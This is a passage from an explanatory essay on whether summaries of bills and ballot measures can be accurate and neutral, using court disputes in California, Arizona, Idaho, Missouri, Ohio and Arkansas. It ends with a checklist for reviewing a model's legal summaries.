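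The group's third title scored 9.2. Higgins (2025) reports in *Arkansas Laws Requiring Petition Signers to Show ID and Read Ballot* that Griffin made "a few minor changes" so that it would comply, and then certified it. The new score was 8.9, which he accepted because he reads "above eighth grade" as ninth grade or higher. Shortening the average sentence by less than one word is enough to lower a score by 0.3, so the changes probably didn't make the title noticeably easier to read. Griffin also warned the group that a court challenge to the title might still succeed, partly because the proposal was complex and might have far-reaching effects.

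By then Protect AR Rights had joined a federal lawsuit against this and other restrictions on petitions. On 19 November 2025 Judge Timothy Brooks of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. In *League of Women Voters of Arkansas v. Cole Jester* (2025), he found that Act 602 probably violated the right to free speech because it dictated the kinds of words and sentences sponsors could use to describe their own measures.

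The state had defended the Act by pointing to a medical marijuana amendment that voters passed in 2016, whose title scored 18.1. Brooks replied that the state had no evidence that this title had confused anyone, and that the Arkansas Supreme Court had found it fair. A title on that subject could also hardly avoid the words "medical" and "marijuana", which have seven syllables between them. The title of the legislature's own 2024 amendment scored 19.3.

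Brooks expected the formula to make titles longer, because sponsors would need more words and sentences to cover the same content. Titles could already be very long. The approved title for an earlier referendum, on an education law of more than 100 pages, had over 8,000 words. Few voters would finish a title that long, even if its sentences were short.

The injunction stopped the secretary of state, Cole Jester, from enforcing Act 602 against Protect AR Rights, but it covered no other sponsor's title. Brooks dismissed Griffin from the case because Griffin had already certified the group's title.

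On 30 June 2026 the same judge dismissed the entire challenge to Act 602 without deciding whether the Act is constitutional. In *League of Women Voters of Arkansas v. Cole Jester* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas relied on a provision that Jester's lawyers had newly pointed out. The provision bars the secretary of state from rejecting a petition because its sponsor failed to comply with the section of the code that contains the reading-level limit. The court found the claim moot because Jester, as secretary of state, had no power to enforce the limit, which left nothing for the court to forbid.

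The result is easy to misreport because the same order held a "reading requirement" unconstitutional. That requirement came from Act 274, under which people had to read a ballot title, or hear it read aloud, before signing a petition. The order did not stop Griffin from continuing to apply Act 602 to new titles.

### The plain-language reply

Supporters of plain language can answer that the problem was bad rewriting in Massachusetts and bad measurement in Arkansas. Neither case shows that accurate rewriting is impossible. Campbell could have dropped the phrase "other than interest, dividends or capital gain income" and added an eleven-word sentence that voters could follow, such as "The tax rate on most long-term capital gains would fall too."

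A summary with a low reading score can also be accurate. Here is another summary of the deposit bill: "When a tenancy ends, the landlord has 30 days to pay back the deposit. A landlord who serves notice of damage has 90 days from that notice." It scores 6.3 and keeps both deadlines. It is seven words longer than the version that scored 12.3, which would matter under a tight word limit. The movement judges plainness by whether readers can use a text, and syllable counts don't measure that.

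The two sides have also argued over a plain sentence in Australia's constitution: "Trade commerce and intercourse between the States shall be absolutely free." It led to a great deal of litigation over its meaning. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Plain English and objections to it in the law* blames the framers' failure to work out their policy precisely, not the simple wording. That is a good defence of plain drafting, but it doesn't help a summariser much. Anyone summarising the sentence before the courts had interpreted it would have had to repeat the vagueness or guess how judges would resolve it.

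By 2007 Bennion was calling the plain-language movement "misconceived and hopeless". He accused it of ignoring legal expertise and of endangering the public by trusting lay people with lawyers' work. The solicitor Mark Adler wrote the most direct reply, *In support of plain law* (2008). He said that nobody in the movement denies that law is an expertise, and that a reputable plain-language writer works with a lawyer who specialises in the subject, or at least has one check the result. He also argued that keeping legal texts obscure doesn't protect most people, because they can't afford a lawyer and have to manage without advice.

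Adler also conceded that a translation of a legal text will always differ from the original, because otherwise the translation could serve as the law. He took this as a reason to write the law itself in plain words, so that nobody needs a translation. But a summariser can't redraft the bill, so when applied to summaries, his concession supports much of the sceptics' case.

Adler's reply defeats the claim that plain words can't state the law accurately, but not the weaker claim that a summariser needs to know the surrounding law. His own safeguard depends on a specialist who has that knowledge. Campbell's office had lawyers to write its summary, and the summary still misled voters about one of the three classes of income. A service that uses a model to summarise every bill in its database is unlikely to have a specialist check each one.

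## The view that no single summary is neutral

A specialist who knows all the surrounding law can keep false statements out of a summary, but still has to decide what to include. People who hold the third view think these decisions always favour somebody. They can agree that lawyers should write more plainly and that an expert should check the result. But they expect that two careful, equally well-informed writers could summarise the same measure accurately and still help opposite campaigns, and that nobody could tell from the measure itself which summary was neutral.

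### Choices that every summariser makes

The accurate summary of the invented deposit bill contains no loaded words: "Landlords must return deposits within 30 days after a tenancy ends, or within 90 days of serving notice of damage." It could also be written without loaded words as "Tenants must get their deposits back within 30 days after a tenancy ends, or within 90 days after their landlord serves notice of damage." Both state the same rule, but the first presents it as a landlord's duty and the second as a tenant's right. Copying the bill's own order doesn't solve the problem, because sponsors, who aren't neutral, write the bills.

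The writer also has to choose a baseline to compare the bill with. Neither version mentions that the 30-day deadline is new while the 90-day deadline already exists. A tenants' group would want readers to know that landlords currently have no deadline in ordinary cases. A landlords' group might prefer a comparison with what most landlords already do, which could make the bill seem unnecessary. Both comparisons might be true, but a 20-word summary has little room for either.

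A summary of a longer measure must also leave out most of the provisions. The view is strongest here, because the campaigns often disagree about which provisions matter. If a measure raises a tax to pay for schools, supporters will think it is mainly about schools and opponents will think it is mainly about the tax. A summary that mentions both still has to put one first.

### What Proposition 39 would have done

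California's Proposition 39, which voters decided in November 2026, illustrates all these choices. It would have added one section, in three parts, to the state constitution, according to the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*.

Subdivision (a) would have required officials to keep accurate voter lists and to use "best efforts" to check voters' sworn statements of citizenship against government data. Each year they would have had to report the percentage of each county's voters whose citizenship they had verified.

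Under subdivision (b), anyone voting in person "shall present government-issued identification". Anyone voting by mail "shall provide" the last four digits of a number from such identification, which had to match the number they had chosen for their registration. Officials "shall only count" a regular or provisional ballot after checking who cast it. A provisional ballot is one that officials set aside until they confirm that it should count. The state would also have had to give a free voter ID card to any eligible voter who asked for one.

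Subdivision (c) dealt with enforcement. Citizens could have gone to court over violations, the state auditor would have checked compliance every two years, and the legislature would have had to pass laws to fill in the details.

Under existing law, mail voters sign the envelope and officials compare the signature with their records. People who vote in person usually just sign a list. The Legislative Analyst, a nonpartisan state office, explains this in the analysis printed with the California Secretary of State's *Official Title and Summary*. The office adds that about 13 million of the 16 million Californians who voted in November 2024 used a mail ballot, so the four-digit rule would have affected far more people than the rule for polling places.

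### Three official descriptions of the same text

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the measure twice. In September 2025 he wrote a circulating title and summary, which supporters had to use while collecting signatures. The California Secretary of State's *Official Top Funders* (2026) gives that title as "Establishes additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements". On 3 July 2026 Bonta certified a different title for the ballot, "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification". The text of the measure had not changed in between. The Legislative Analyst then wrote short statements of what a "yes" and a "no" vote would mean.

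| | Circulating title and summary | Certified title and summary | Analyst's yes/no statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes first | New requirements | A prohibition on voting | Information that voters would have to present |
| Baseline | People already swear that they are citizens and identify themselves when they register | None | Signatures establish voters' identity |
| What happens to voters who don't comply | Not mentioned | They can't vote, or their ballots don't count | Not mentioned |
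| State voter ID card | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Citizenship checks | In the title, and as an annual report | As an annual report only | Not mentioned |

Supporters preferred the circulating title, but it has weaknesses too. It doesn't tell voters that some ballots would go uncounted. It also leaves unclear who must verify citizenship, and readers could easily think that voters must. The one-line description of Lathan's (2026) news report, *California voters reject conservative voter ID proposal*, makes that mistake. It states that people would have had to prove their citizenship to vote, whereas the operative text requires officials to verify it.

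The certified version makes the consequence for voters clear but leaves out the free card, which makes that consequence less severe. The ballot label had room to mention the card. CalMatters' *Proposition 39* reproduces the label, which uses 61 of the 75 words allowed, and "Requires state to provide free voter ID card on request" would have added ten. Opponents might have objected even to "free", because they argued in the voter guide that people would still pay for transport, time off work and the documents needed to get a card.

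### The argument over "prohibits"

Californians for Voter ID, the committee behind the measure, went to court in late July to have the title changed. In its *Verified Petition for Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), the committee argued that Proposition 39 would not prohibit any citizen from voting, because it governed only which ballots officials count. Mail voters would not have to present identification to anyone, just write four digits on an envelope. The committee also complained that the label left out citizenship checks and list maintenance. It cited the circulating title and the Analyst's statements as proof that Bonta could have used impartial wording.

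California Attorney General Bonta's lawyers replied in the *Answer to Verified Petition for Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) that the committee kept quoting the first four words of the title and ignoring the rest, which began with "unless". They argued that a ballot nobody may count is not a vote in any useful sense, and that the committee wanted a description that gave the rule but hid the penalty for breaking it.

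On citizenship checks, the lawyers argued that officials already had to keep accurate lists, that "best efforts" was too vague to describe, and that the summary covered the one clearly new duty, the annual report. They also used word counts to argue that Bonta had given the subject enough space. Subdivision (a) took up 13.5% of the measure, 12.7% of the supporters' own argument in the voter guide, and 17 words out of 100 in the summary.

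Length is a poor guide to importance, even though counting words sounds like a neutral way to choose what a summary includes. A summary of the Massachusetts tax petition based on word counts would have left out capital gains, because the petition never mentioned them.

Californians for Voter ID's *Petitioners Reply in Support of Petition for Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) contains the committee's best argument, which is that California already refuses to count a mail ballot if the signature doesn't match, yet nobody describes that rule as prohibiting citizens from voting. The comparison suggests that people use "prohibits" for new conditions and treat old ones as ordinary procedure, which makes any new condition look harsher than the one already in place. It doesn't make the certified title false.

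Both sides also cited the titles of earlier initiatives. Six of eight earlier voter ID initiatives submitted in the past twenty years had received similar "prohibits" wording, including one from Jerry Brown in 2009 and one from Kamala Harris in 2013. The committee answered that the Brown and Harris titles limited the prohibition to voting "at the polls", which the 2026 title did not. That is correct, and two of the other four titles had the same limit, but the last two referred to voting in general. The precedents make it less likely that Bonta invented the wording to damage this measure. He also changed the titles of all nine citizen initiatives on the November ballot, so changing this one was not unusual. But Brown and Harris were Democrats, as Bonta is, so their use of similar wording is weak evidence that it is neutral.

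### The ruling and the vote

Judge Jennifer Rockwell upheld the certified title on 6 August. She gave two reasons why "prohibits" was accurate in the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Minutes* (2026). First, the measure required people to present identification when casting a ballot in person, so it restricted casting as well as counting. Second, even if it had restricted only counting, voting means more than handing in a ballot, because someone whose ballot will not count has not chosen or decided anything.

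Her second reason is convincing, because people who learned that officials had thrown out their ballots would hardly feel that they had voted. Her treatment of mail ballots is less convincing. She held that the four digits are a form of government-issued identification, and that voters would have had to show officials a document anyway for the number to be verified. But the measure defines government-issued identification as "documentation", and it doesn't require voters to show a document when they choose a number. She also accepted that the duty to verify citizenship reflected existing law, although the Legislative Analyst had listed it first among the measure's requirements.

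Rockwell could order a change to the certified title only on "clear and convincing proof" that it was false, misleading or otherwise contrary to the state's election code, so she did not have to find it the fairest title available. The law also gives the attorney general wide discretion. She therefore treated the circulating title and the Analyst's wording as irrelevant, and quoted an earlier court's remark that there will always be "a multitude of ways" to describe a measure. The court took this as a reason to leave the official's choice alone, but people who hold the third view would take it as a reason not to rely on one official's choice.

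The political scientist Thad Kousser said in KPBS's *Lawsuit over voter ID initiative language is a California tradition* (2026) that California invites lawsuits over ballot titles by having a partisan elected official write them. Republicans there have tried without success to move the job to an office such as the Legislative Analyst's.

The Secretary of State had to finish the voter guide by 10 August. Democracy Docket's *California Proposition 39 Ballot Language Challenge* (2026) lists no appeal, and the certified title stayed on the ballot. Voters rejected the measure on 3 November, as CBS News (2026) projected. With 49% of the vote counted, 60% was against it, according to *California Voters Reject MAGA-backed Proposition 39* (2026), a statement from the ACLU of Northern California, which opposed the measure.

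The result can't show whether the title mattered. Every voter had the same label, so there is no comparison group that saw the circulating title, and the campaigns gave people many other reasons to vote either way. Polls and experiments that vary the wording are better evidence.

### Approximate neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about AI systems in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They define political neutrality as the absence of bias and argue that no system can achieve it, because people disagree about what counts as neutral and because bias can enter through the training data, the algorithm's design and the way users phrase their questions. They also doubt that complete neutrality would always be desirable. But they borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

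Four of these proposals apply to a single answer. If a voter asked a chatbot about Proposition 39, it could refuse to discuss the measure. It could avoid the contested part and offer only uncontroversial facts, such as the four-digit rule. It could set out several reasonable views, an approach the researchers call reasonable pluralism. Or it could give a one-sided answer and acknowledge the slant. The other proposals concern whole systems and the market for them. They include treating users with different politics consistently, disclosing a system's known biases, and giving people a choice of systems with different leanings.

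Each of these approaches has a drawback. A chatbot that refuses to explain Proposition 39 avoids favouring a side in its own words, but it leaves the voter with the attorney general's wording. If people can choose between systems, most may pick one that agrees with them. Reasonable pluralism looks the most promising for summaries, although somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable.

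If neutrality comes in degrees, the claim that no summary is perfectly neutral is true but matters less than how close a writer can get. In the Proposition 39 case, the supporters accepted two official descriptions of their measure, and Bonta never argued that his earlier title had been biased. The opposing campaign wasn't a party to the lawsuit, so this isn't quite agreement between the campaigns. Still, wording that one side endorses and an ally of the other side wrote is probably more neutral than wording that one side goes to court to remove.

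The Analyst's statement achieved this partly by being vague. It describes a "yes" vote as requiring voters to present "additional identifying information", and nobody could tell from that phrase that they would need an ID at the polling place. A label could be more informative and still give each side less to object to:

> The proposal would require voters to show government-issued identification when voting in person, or to write the last four digits of an identification number on the ballot envelope when voting by mail. Ballots that fail this check would not count. The state would provide a free ID card on request.

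This invented label is 70 words long, including the official cost estimate and the words "Initiative constitutional amendment". It mentions the penalty that Bonta thought voters should know about, and distinguishes mail voters from other voters, as the supporters wanted. It still leaves out citizenship checks, and it puts in-person voting first although most Californians vote by mail. A campaigner could object to either choice, but neither objection seems as serious as the dispute over "prohibits".

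### Showing several summaries together

Those who think no single summary is neutral often prefer to print more than one. In California's voter guide, the Secretary of State already prints a short statement from each campaign alongside the attorney general's summary and the Analyst's account. The statement in favour of Proposition 39 called it a "bipartisan solution", while the one against called it part of "Trump's voter suppression agenda". Readers can easily see that both campaigns are trying to persuade them, but persuasion is harder to notice in a title that carries the state's authority.

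The ballot has room for only one description. Bonta's lawyers argued that voters never see the title alone, because the rest of the label is next to it and the guide contains much more. The committee replied that someone filling in a ballot doesn't have the guide in front of them. That is true of some voters, but the many who vote at home could have it on the table. A chatbot doesn't have the ballot's space limit and could easily show separate summaries, one acceptable to each side.

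A simpler remedy is to disclose the choices behind a summary. Bonta could have explained in a note that his summary left out list maintenance because he considered that duty existing law. Readers who disagreed would have known what to look up. A ballot has little room for such a note, but a website or chatbot could put it under the summary.

Pairing statements works badly when one of them is false. The guide prints a full argument and a rebuttal from each side in the same format, including *Argument in Favor of Proposition 39*, published by the California Secretary of State. A notice below says the arguments "have not been checked for accuracy by any official agency". The Daily Journal's *California legislative leaders challenge Proposition 39 ballot arguments* (2026) reported that the Democratic leaders of both chambers of the legislature sued in July over the supporters' draft. According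 to CALÓ News, they objected to claims that the measure "saves money" and "makes it easier to vote". Neither phrase appears in the printed arguments.

The first claim shows why balance isn't enough. Supporters said the measure "saves money", while opponents argued that it would waste hundreds of millions of dollars. The Legislative Analyst had estimated a yearly cost of between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions, and thought that any savings were unlikely to exceed it. The opponents had picked the top of that range, and the supporters were wrong to claim a net saving. A model that presented both claims as the views of the two sides would have been even-handed but misleading, because readers might reasonably have concluded that nobody knew or that the truth lay in the middle.

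### Citizen panels

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review deals with this problem by having ordinary voters question the campaigns. About two dozen people, selected at random to resemble the state's electorate, spend several days on one measure and hear from both campaigns and independent experts. They then write a page for the official voters' pamphlet with the findings they think voters most need and arguments for and against the measure.

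Gastil and Knobloch (2020), who have studied the reviews from the beginning, describe the first official ones in *Hope for Democracy*. In 2010 a panel examined a measure to set longer mandatory sentences for repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. The panel found that the measure would give prosecutors more leverage in plea bargaining. Few voters would have worked that out from the text, because it depends on how courts and prosecutors already operate. The pamphlet showed how many panellists agreed with each finding, so readers could see which were contested.

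The panel opposed the sentencing measure by 21 to 3, but voters passed it. A second panel narrowly favoured a medical marijuana measure, which voters rejected. The panels didn't decide these elections, but their main purpose was to inform people, and there is better evidence that they did this. Már and Gastil (2020), in *Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning*, found that reading the panels' statements made voters' factual beliefs more accurate, even when the facts didn't suit their politics.

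A panel still has to select findings, and a different two dozen people might select others. But panellists have less reason than a campaign or a partisan official to choose findings that help one side, and they have to persuade one another before they write anything. Time is the bigger obstacle, since Oregon has reviewed only one or two measures in a typical election year, while a bill-tracking service may need summaries of thousands of bills. A panel could still help such a service by reviewing a few disputed summaries and explaining which omissions would have misled the panellists.

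## What courts have been able to decide about disputed ballot summaries

Courts can decide many more disputes about ballot summaries than citizen panels, which need several days for each measure, and judges have to explain their decisions. Their rulings are therefore useful evidence on whether people can judge the fairness of a summary they didn't write. Judges hear from both sides and have the operative text and existing law in front of them. If they agree that a certain fault makes a summary unfair, a reviewer could look for the same fault in a model's summary. A ruling that upholds a summary is weaker evidence that it is fair, because judges usually ask only whether the official's wording was lawful, and a slanted summary can be lawful.

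### Who writes the summaries, and what judges ask

Idaho's attorney general writes a ballot measure's titles, and he and the secretary of state write a statement of what a "yes" and a "no" vote would do. In *Idahoans United for Women & Families v. Labrador*, Zahn (2025) explained that the Idaho Supreme Court reviews the titles for "substantial compliance", so judges ask whether the wording does what the statute requires, not whether they could improve it. In *Idahoans United for Women and Families v. Phil McGrane*, Moeller (2026) applied the same test to the yes/no statements, although the statute on those statements doesn't require neutrality.

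Arizona officials write two descriptions of each measure. The secretary of state drafts a title for the ballot, which the attorney general must approve. The Legislative Council, a body of state lawmakers, writes a longer analysis for a pamphlet sent to voters' homes. The analysis must be impartial, but judges uphold it if "reasonable minds could conclude" that it is (King, 2025, *Arizona for Abortion Access v. Montenegro*). The rules for the title call for the measure's "principal provisions" and its effect on existing law (quoted in McDowell, 2026, *Under Advisement Ruling*).

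In Missouri, the secretary of state summarises initiatives, and the legislature can summarise its own measures. Judges there can replace any wording that is "insufficient or unfair", according to *Suggestions in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Judgment* (2026), a court filing by the campaign group People Not Politicians. Ohio judges have much less freedom and can reject the state Ballot Board's wording only if it would "mislead, deceive, or defraud the voters", as the Athens County Independent (2024) reported. Alaska requires a "true and impartial" summary, according to Smith's *Alaska Supreme Court affirms state's election ballot measure language, with one change* (2026).

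| Text | Who writes it | What the law asks for | When judges step in | Who corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska ballot summary | Lieutenant governor and Division of Elections | A true and impartial summary | When it falls short of that | The same officials |
| Arizona ballot title | Secretary of state, with the attorney general's approval | Principal provisions in up to 50 words, and the change in existing law | When it breaks the statute, or is false or clearly misleading | The same officials |
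| Arizona pamphlet analysis | Legislative Council | An impartial analysis in clear, concise terms | When no reasonable person could think it complies | The Council, unless the court just deletes a passage |
| Idaho ballot titles | Attorney general | A true and impartial statement of purpose | When it doesn't substantially comply | Attorney general |
| Idaho yes/no statements | Attorney general and secretary of state | A clear and concise statement of the vote's effect | When it doesn't substantially comply | The same officials |
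| Missouri ballot summary | Secretary of state or legislature | A sufficient and fair summary | When it is insufficient or unfair | The court |
| Ohio ballot language | Ballot Board | Wording that doesn't mislead voters | When it would mislead, deceive or defraud them | Ballot Board |

None of these tests requires a ballot summary to be the fairest possible. That includes California's, under which challengers to the Proposition 39 title needed "clear and convincing proof."

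### Old law presented as new

In 2025 Missouri's legislature proposed making it much harder for citizens to amend the state constitution. A citizens' amendment would need a majority in each of the state's eight congressional districts as well as statewide. At 2024 turnout levels, about 5% of the state's voters, all in one district, could block an amendment that everyone else supported.

Voters would have learned this only from the fourth bullet point of the ballot summary. The first three described rules that Missouri already had, including one against campaign donations from abroad and one that punishes fraud in collecting signatures. In February 2026 Judge Daniel Green, a Republican, ordered those three removed as misleading, according to *Judge strips 'ballot candy' from plan* (Hancock, 2026). "Ballot candy" is the challengers' name for popular provisions that make an unpopular measure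 more appealing.

Arizona's Supreme Court has corrected the same fault twice, in earlier cases that King describes. In one, the Legislative Council told voters that a measure would allow them to control civil lawsuits, which they could already do. In the other, the Council repeatedly called a measure a "tax increase" without explaining that it would replace an expiring temporary tax at the same rate. Judges can decide disputes like these with some confidence because they can look up the existing law.

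### Predictions about lawsuits and other votes

Predictions about a measure's effects are harder to judge. One Missouri initiative would add 23 words to the state constitution, making education a "fundamental right" and requiring the state to provide good free public schools. Denny Hoskins, the Republican secretary of state, wrote that it would "potentially eliminate" scholarships for disabled and low-income students. Judge Christopher Limbaugh rejected this wording in 2025, Hanshaw reports in *Judge orders rewrite of ballot summary for Mo. public education initiative petition*, because a summary had to keep to the measure's "legal and probable effects" and the scholarships would end only if somebody sued and won. Limbaugh took "potentially" as a sign that the effect was less than probable.

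The prediction had some basis. Hanshaw reports in *Missouri appeals court rejects Secretary of State's ballot language* that a mother whose disabled child received a scholarship tried to defend Hoskins's wording. Her lawyers argued that people would use the amendment to challenge the scholarship programme in court. An appeals court threw out her case because private parties in Missouri may challenge an official summary but not defend one. Some voters would want to know about the risk, but they would also need to know that it depended on a lawsuit.

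In August 2026 Arizona's Supreme Court allowed a prediction about one ballot measure and struck out a prediction about another. *Court OKs ballot language on election law initiative* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the justices unanimously accepted a statement by Adrian Fontes, the Democratic secretary of state, that Proposition 144 "may make it harder to challenge election laws". Proposition 144 is a set of election rules from the Republican legislature. The court struck out a statement by Republicans on the Legislative Council that Proposition 212, an initiative to restrict school vouchers, would let its sponsor sue families who broke the new rules.

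Chief Justice Ann Scott Timmer thought it more likely that the sponsor could go to court only to have the measure enforced or to defend it. *Arizona Supreme Court rejects GOP-written Prop. 212 explanation* (Riley and Fischer, 2026) reports that she called the Council's wording "argumentative, speculative, and non-neutral". The results may have differed partly because titles and analyses have different rules. The Council had also presented a doubtful reading of the initiative as settled, whereas Fontes wrote "may". But Hoskins had hedged too, and lost, so a cautious word doesn't always make a prediction acceptable to a court.

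Judges sometimes remove a statement that is both true and useful, as happened in another Arizona dispute. The legislature's Proposition 145 would have stopped the state from taking back voucher money from military families. It would also have voided any law that took such money back, including the law's unrelated parts, from 1 November 2026, two days before the election. Fontes and the attorney general, Kris Mayes, also a Democrat, opened the ballot title with "Would nullify Proposition 212 (below) if voters enact it this election".

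McDowell, a trial judge, barred this wording because Arizona law requires the "essential change in the existing law", and Proposition 212 was not a law and might never become one. He didn't find the wording false. Gomez (2026) reports in *GOP referral that would prevent school voucher regulations blocked from the ballot* that the first measure would indeed have cancelled the second if both had passed.

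The conflict between Propositions 145 and 212 was probably the most useful fact in the title for someone voting on both measures. A chatbot isn't bound by Arizona's statute and could mention the conflict in a separate sentence: "If voters pass both measures, Proposition 145 would cancel Proposition 212."

### Missing features and dropped exceptions

Idaho's Reproductive Freedom and Privacy Act, an initiative to legalise abortion, went before the state's supreme court in 2025 and 2026. The attorney general, Raúl Labrador, had to describe it in a title of no more than 20 words. He wrote that it would establish a right to abortion "up to fetus viability" and a right to make decisions about one's own body. The court sent the title back, although nobody disputed that the initiative would do those things.

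Labrador counted at least ten key features in the initiative, while its sponsors counted three. Zahn compared the initiative with existing law and found four changes: a right to abortion before viability, a right after viability to protect the woman's health, protection for healthcare providers, and a right to reproductive freedom and privacy. Labrador's title had covered the first and the last. The Idaho Attorney General's Office pointed out that the text had 1,226 words and that the sponsors' proposed title had missed some of the same features.

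The court might have accepted a vaguer title. In an earlier case it had approved "An act establishing state policies regarding homosexuality" for an initiative with four distinct parts. That title named none of the parts, so it didn't suggest that any were missing. Labrador named two of the four changes, which implied there were only two. Zahn also acknowledged that people would differ about which change mattered most, and that healthcare providers might care most about their own liability. Her method doesn't settle that disagreement, but it gives a summariser a way to identify the changes that might matter most.

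In 2026 the court unanimously rejected the yes/no statements for the same initiative. The "yes" statement omitted the separate right to privacy. More seriously, the "no" statement misdescribed the law that a "no" vote would keep. Labrador and Phil McGrane, the secretary of state, had written that Idaho allowed abortion when necessary to "protect the life of the mother". The statute's wording is "prevent the death of the pregnant woman", which Moeller considered narrower. Labrador and McGrane had also mentioned the exception for rape and incest without its limit to the first trimester.

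Hoskins lost a second Missouri case over an exception left out of his summary. He had written that an initiative against state funding of private education would eliminate programmes for students with special needs, although its text expressly allowed funding for disabled students. An appeals court unanimously rejected that wording in January 2026.

Courts are less predictable about smaller omissions. In August 2026, Alaska's Supreme Court approved nearly all of a summary of a measure to repeal ranked-choice voting, although people on both sides had challenged the summary. The justices ordered one addition, a statement that candidates for governor and lieutenant governor would run separately. Smith reports that the state had thought this too minor to include, while a lawyer for one group of challengers called it a good change.

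The same month, two Arizona justices said Fontes should have mentioned two provisions of Proposition 144 on citizens-only voting. He had argued that they weren't "principal provisions" and that he had only 50 words. Fischer reports that the majority did not decide the question because it held that the challengers had no right to sue.

### Loaded words

In 2024 an Ohio campaign proposed an amendment to have a citizens' commission draw electoral districts. Courts had found seven earlier maps unconstitutionally gerrymandered, meaning politicians had drawn them to favour their own party. The amendment's text included a promise to "ban partisan gerrymandering", but the Republican-controlled Ballot Board told voters that the new commission would be "required to gerrymander".

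The campaign challenged the board's wording in the Supreme Court of Ohio and mostly lost (*State ex rel. Citizens Not Politicians v. Ohio Ballot Board*, 2024). Loyola Law School's *Citizens Not Politicians v. Ohio Ballot Board* explains that the board based its phrase on the requirement of statewide partisan proportionality, meaning that each party's share of seats should match its share of the vote. Drawing districts to reach a partisan target is arguably gerrymandering in a literal sense, but most people use the word for maps that give one party an unfair advantage, which the amendment was meant to prevent.

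The majority found the amendment's promise of a ban "of little assistance" in judging the board's use of the word, according to BG Independent Media's *Ohio Supreme Court approves redistricting summary with only two small revisions*. The two revisions concerned judicial review and public input. Court News Ohio (2024) reported that the court's three Democrats dissented and that one of them, Justice Brunner, called the phrase "misleading, deceitful, and a fraud upon the voters".

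In Missouri, Hoskins too used the word "gerrymandered" when he summarized a law that would replace the state's congressional map. He applied it to the existing map, which he said "protects incumbent politicians". According to People Not Politicians, he defended both phrases when the campaign against the new map sued, then admitted that they were argumentative and likely to create prejudice. Hancock's news report applies "gerrymandered" to the new map. Both uses may be defensible, but a neutral summary shouldn't include a word that each side uses about the other's map.

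Democrats have written loaded ballot language too. In April 2026 Virginia's Democratic-led legislature asked voters to allow new congressional districts "to restore fairness in the upcoming elections" (The Washington Times, 2026). The proposed map would have moved four seats towards the Democrats. Voters approved the measure with 51.7% of the vote, but the state's supreme court voided the result because the legislature had broken procedural rules, according to Ballotpedia's *Virginia Supreme Court voids election results for Virginia redistricting referendum* (2026). The court did not rule on the word "fairness".

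Copying the law's own words seems an obvious way to keep a summary neutral, and Arizona's Supreme Court debated this approach in an abortion case. The Legislative Council had followed the wording of each text, using "unborn human being" to describe the existing law and "fetus" to describe the initiative. The initiative's sponsors wanted "fetus" throughout, but the justices upheld the Council's wording by five votes to two. Justice King, for the majority, asked how a judge could decide that a term is too emotional for voters, and thought that following each text was the only clear way to be impartial.

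Timmer, dissenting in the Arizona Supreme Court's *Arizona for Abortion Access v. Montenegro*, replied that if using a statute's wording made a summary impartial, impartiality would mean whatever most legislators had voted for. She argued that nobody would think "sweet, innocent baby" impartial in a voter pamphlet, even if the statute had used those words. The majority denied adopting an absolute rule, but gave few reasons beyond the statute's wording for calling the disputed phrase impartial. A term quoted from the law can still be loaded, even though the writer didn't invent it.

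The court has been stricter with words that drafters add themselves. It once rejected an analysis that described local governments' planning powers as "extensive", because the word wasn't in the law and suggested that the initiative was unnecessary.

Idaho's judges have paid more attention to a word's meaning than to its emotional effect. In the 2025 case, an expert on word choice said that "fetus viability" would provoke a more emotional response than "fetal viability". Zahn considered this evidence but allowed "fetus", because the two phrases mean the same thing.

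The 2026 case ended with a "no" statement that described the law more accurately than the previous version, but in language that was at least as loaded. Labrador and McGrane corrected the exceptions but now wrote that existing law "preserves the life of preborn children by prohibiting abortion". The court accepted the new statement by four votes to one. Zahn dissented, partly because "preborn children" appears neither in Idaho's laws on the legality of abortion nor in the other ballot descriptions.

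### Rewriting, returning and removing

Idaho's court returns faulty wording to the officials who wrote it and then checks the new version. This respects the legislature's choice of drafter, but it also gave Labrador and McGrane the chance to introduce "preborn children". A court that writes the replacement itself avoids that problem, but its judges then have to decide what to emphasize instead of leaving that to officials.

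Missouri has recently tried both methods. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 22, required judges to give the secretary of state three attempts to rewrite an unfair summary before they could rewrite it themselves. Limbaugh therefore sent the education summary back to Hoskins twice. The Supreme Court of Missouri struck down the whole law on 23 January 2026 in *Sean Soendker Nicholson v. State of Missouri*. The bill was originally about ballot summaries, but senators added a power for the attorney general to appeal against orders blocking state laws. Missouri's constitution forbids changing a bill's original purpose in this way.

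The court didn't decide whether legislators may limit judges' power to rewrite summaries, so legislators could try again with a bill that does only that. Judges have the power back for now, and about a week after the ruling, the appeals court used it to correct Hoskins's description of the private-school initiative by adding the exception for disabled students.

A faulty summary rarely leads to the harshest remedy, removal from the ballot. It did for the Massachusetts tax petition because nobody could revise the summary after people had signed. Arizona's Proposition 145 also came off the ballot, but because it combined two amendments that weren't closely enough related, not because of its title.

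Voters are unlikely to get a remedy after the election. The Supreme Court of Missouri heard a challenge to the summary of Proposition A, a minimum-wage measure that had passed in 2024. The court found the summary accurate and let the result stand, though one judge doubted that it could hear such a challenge.

### A checklist from the rulings

The judges agreed most often about accuracy. Idaho's first 2026 ruling, the Missouri decision on special education and the Arizona decision on Proposition 212 were all unanimous. Judges split over the phrases "required to gerrymander", "unborn human being" and "preborn children". The cases are few and the legal tests differ, but they suggest that people who disagree about slant can still agree about legal errors.

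Courts fairly reliably correct a summary that misstates existing law, drops an important exception or presents a doubtful reading as fact. They also tend to correct an incomplete list of major changes. They usually leave emphasis, minor omissions and loaded words with a defensible literal meaning to the drafter. A model's summary should therefore pass at least these checks:

1. **New provisions are new.** "The bill gives landlords 90 days after they serve notice of damage" would fail for the invented deposit bill, because section 12 already does that.
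2. **Existing law is no broader or narrower than described.** "Protect the life" would fail where the statute says "prevent the death".
3. **Exceptions survive.** If the measure spares a group, the summary does not suggest that the group loses out.
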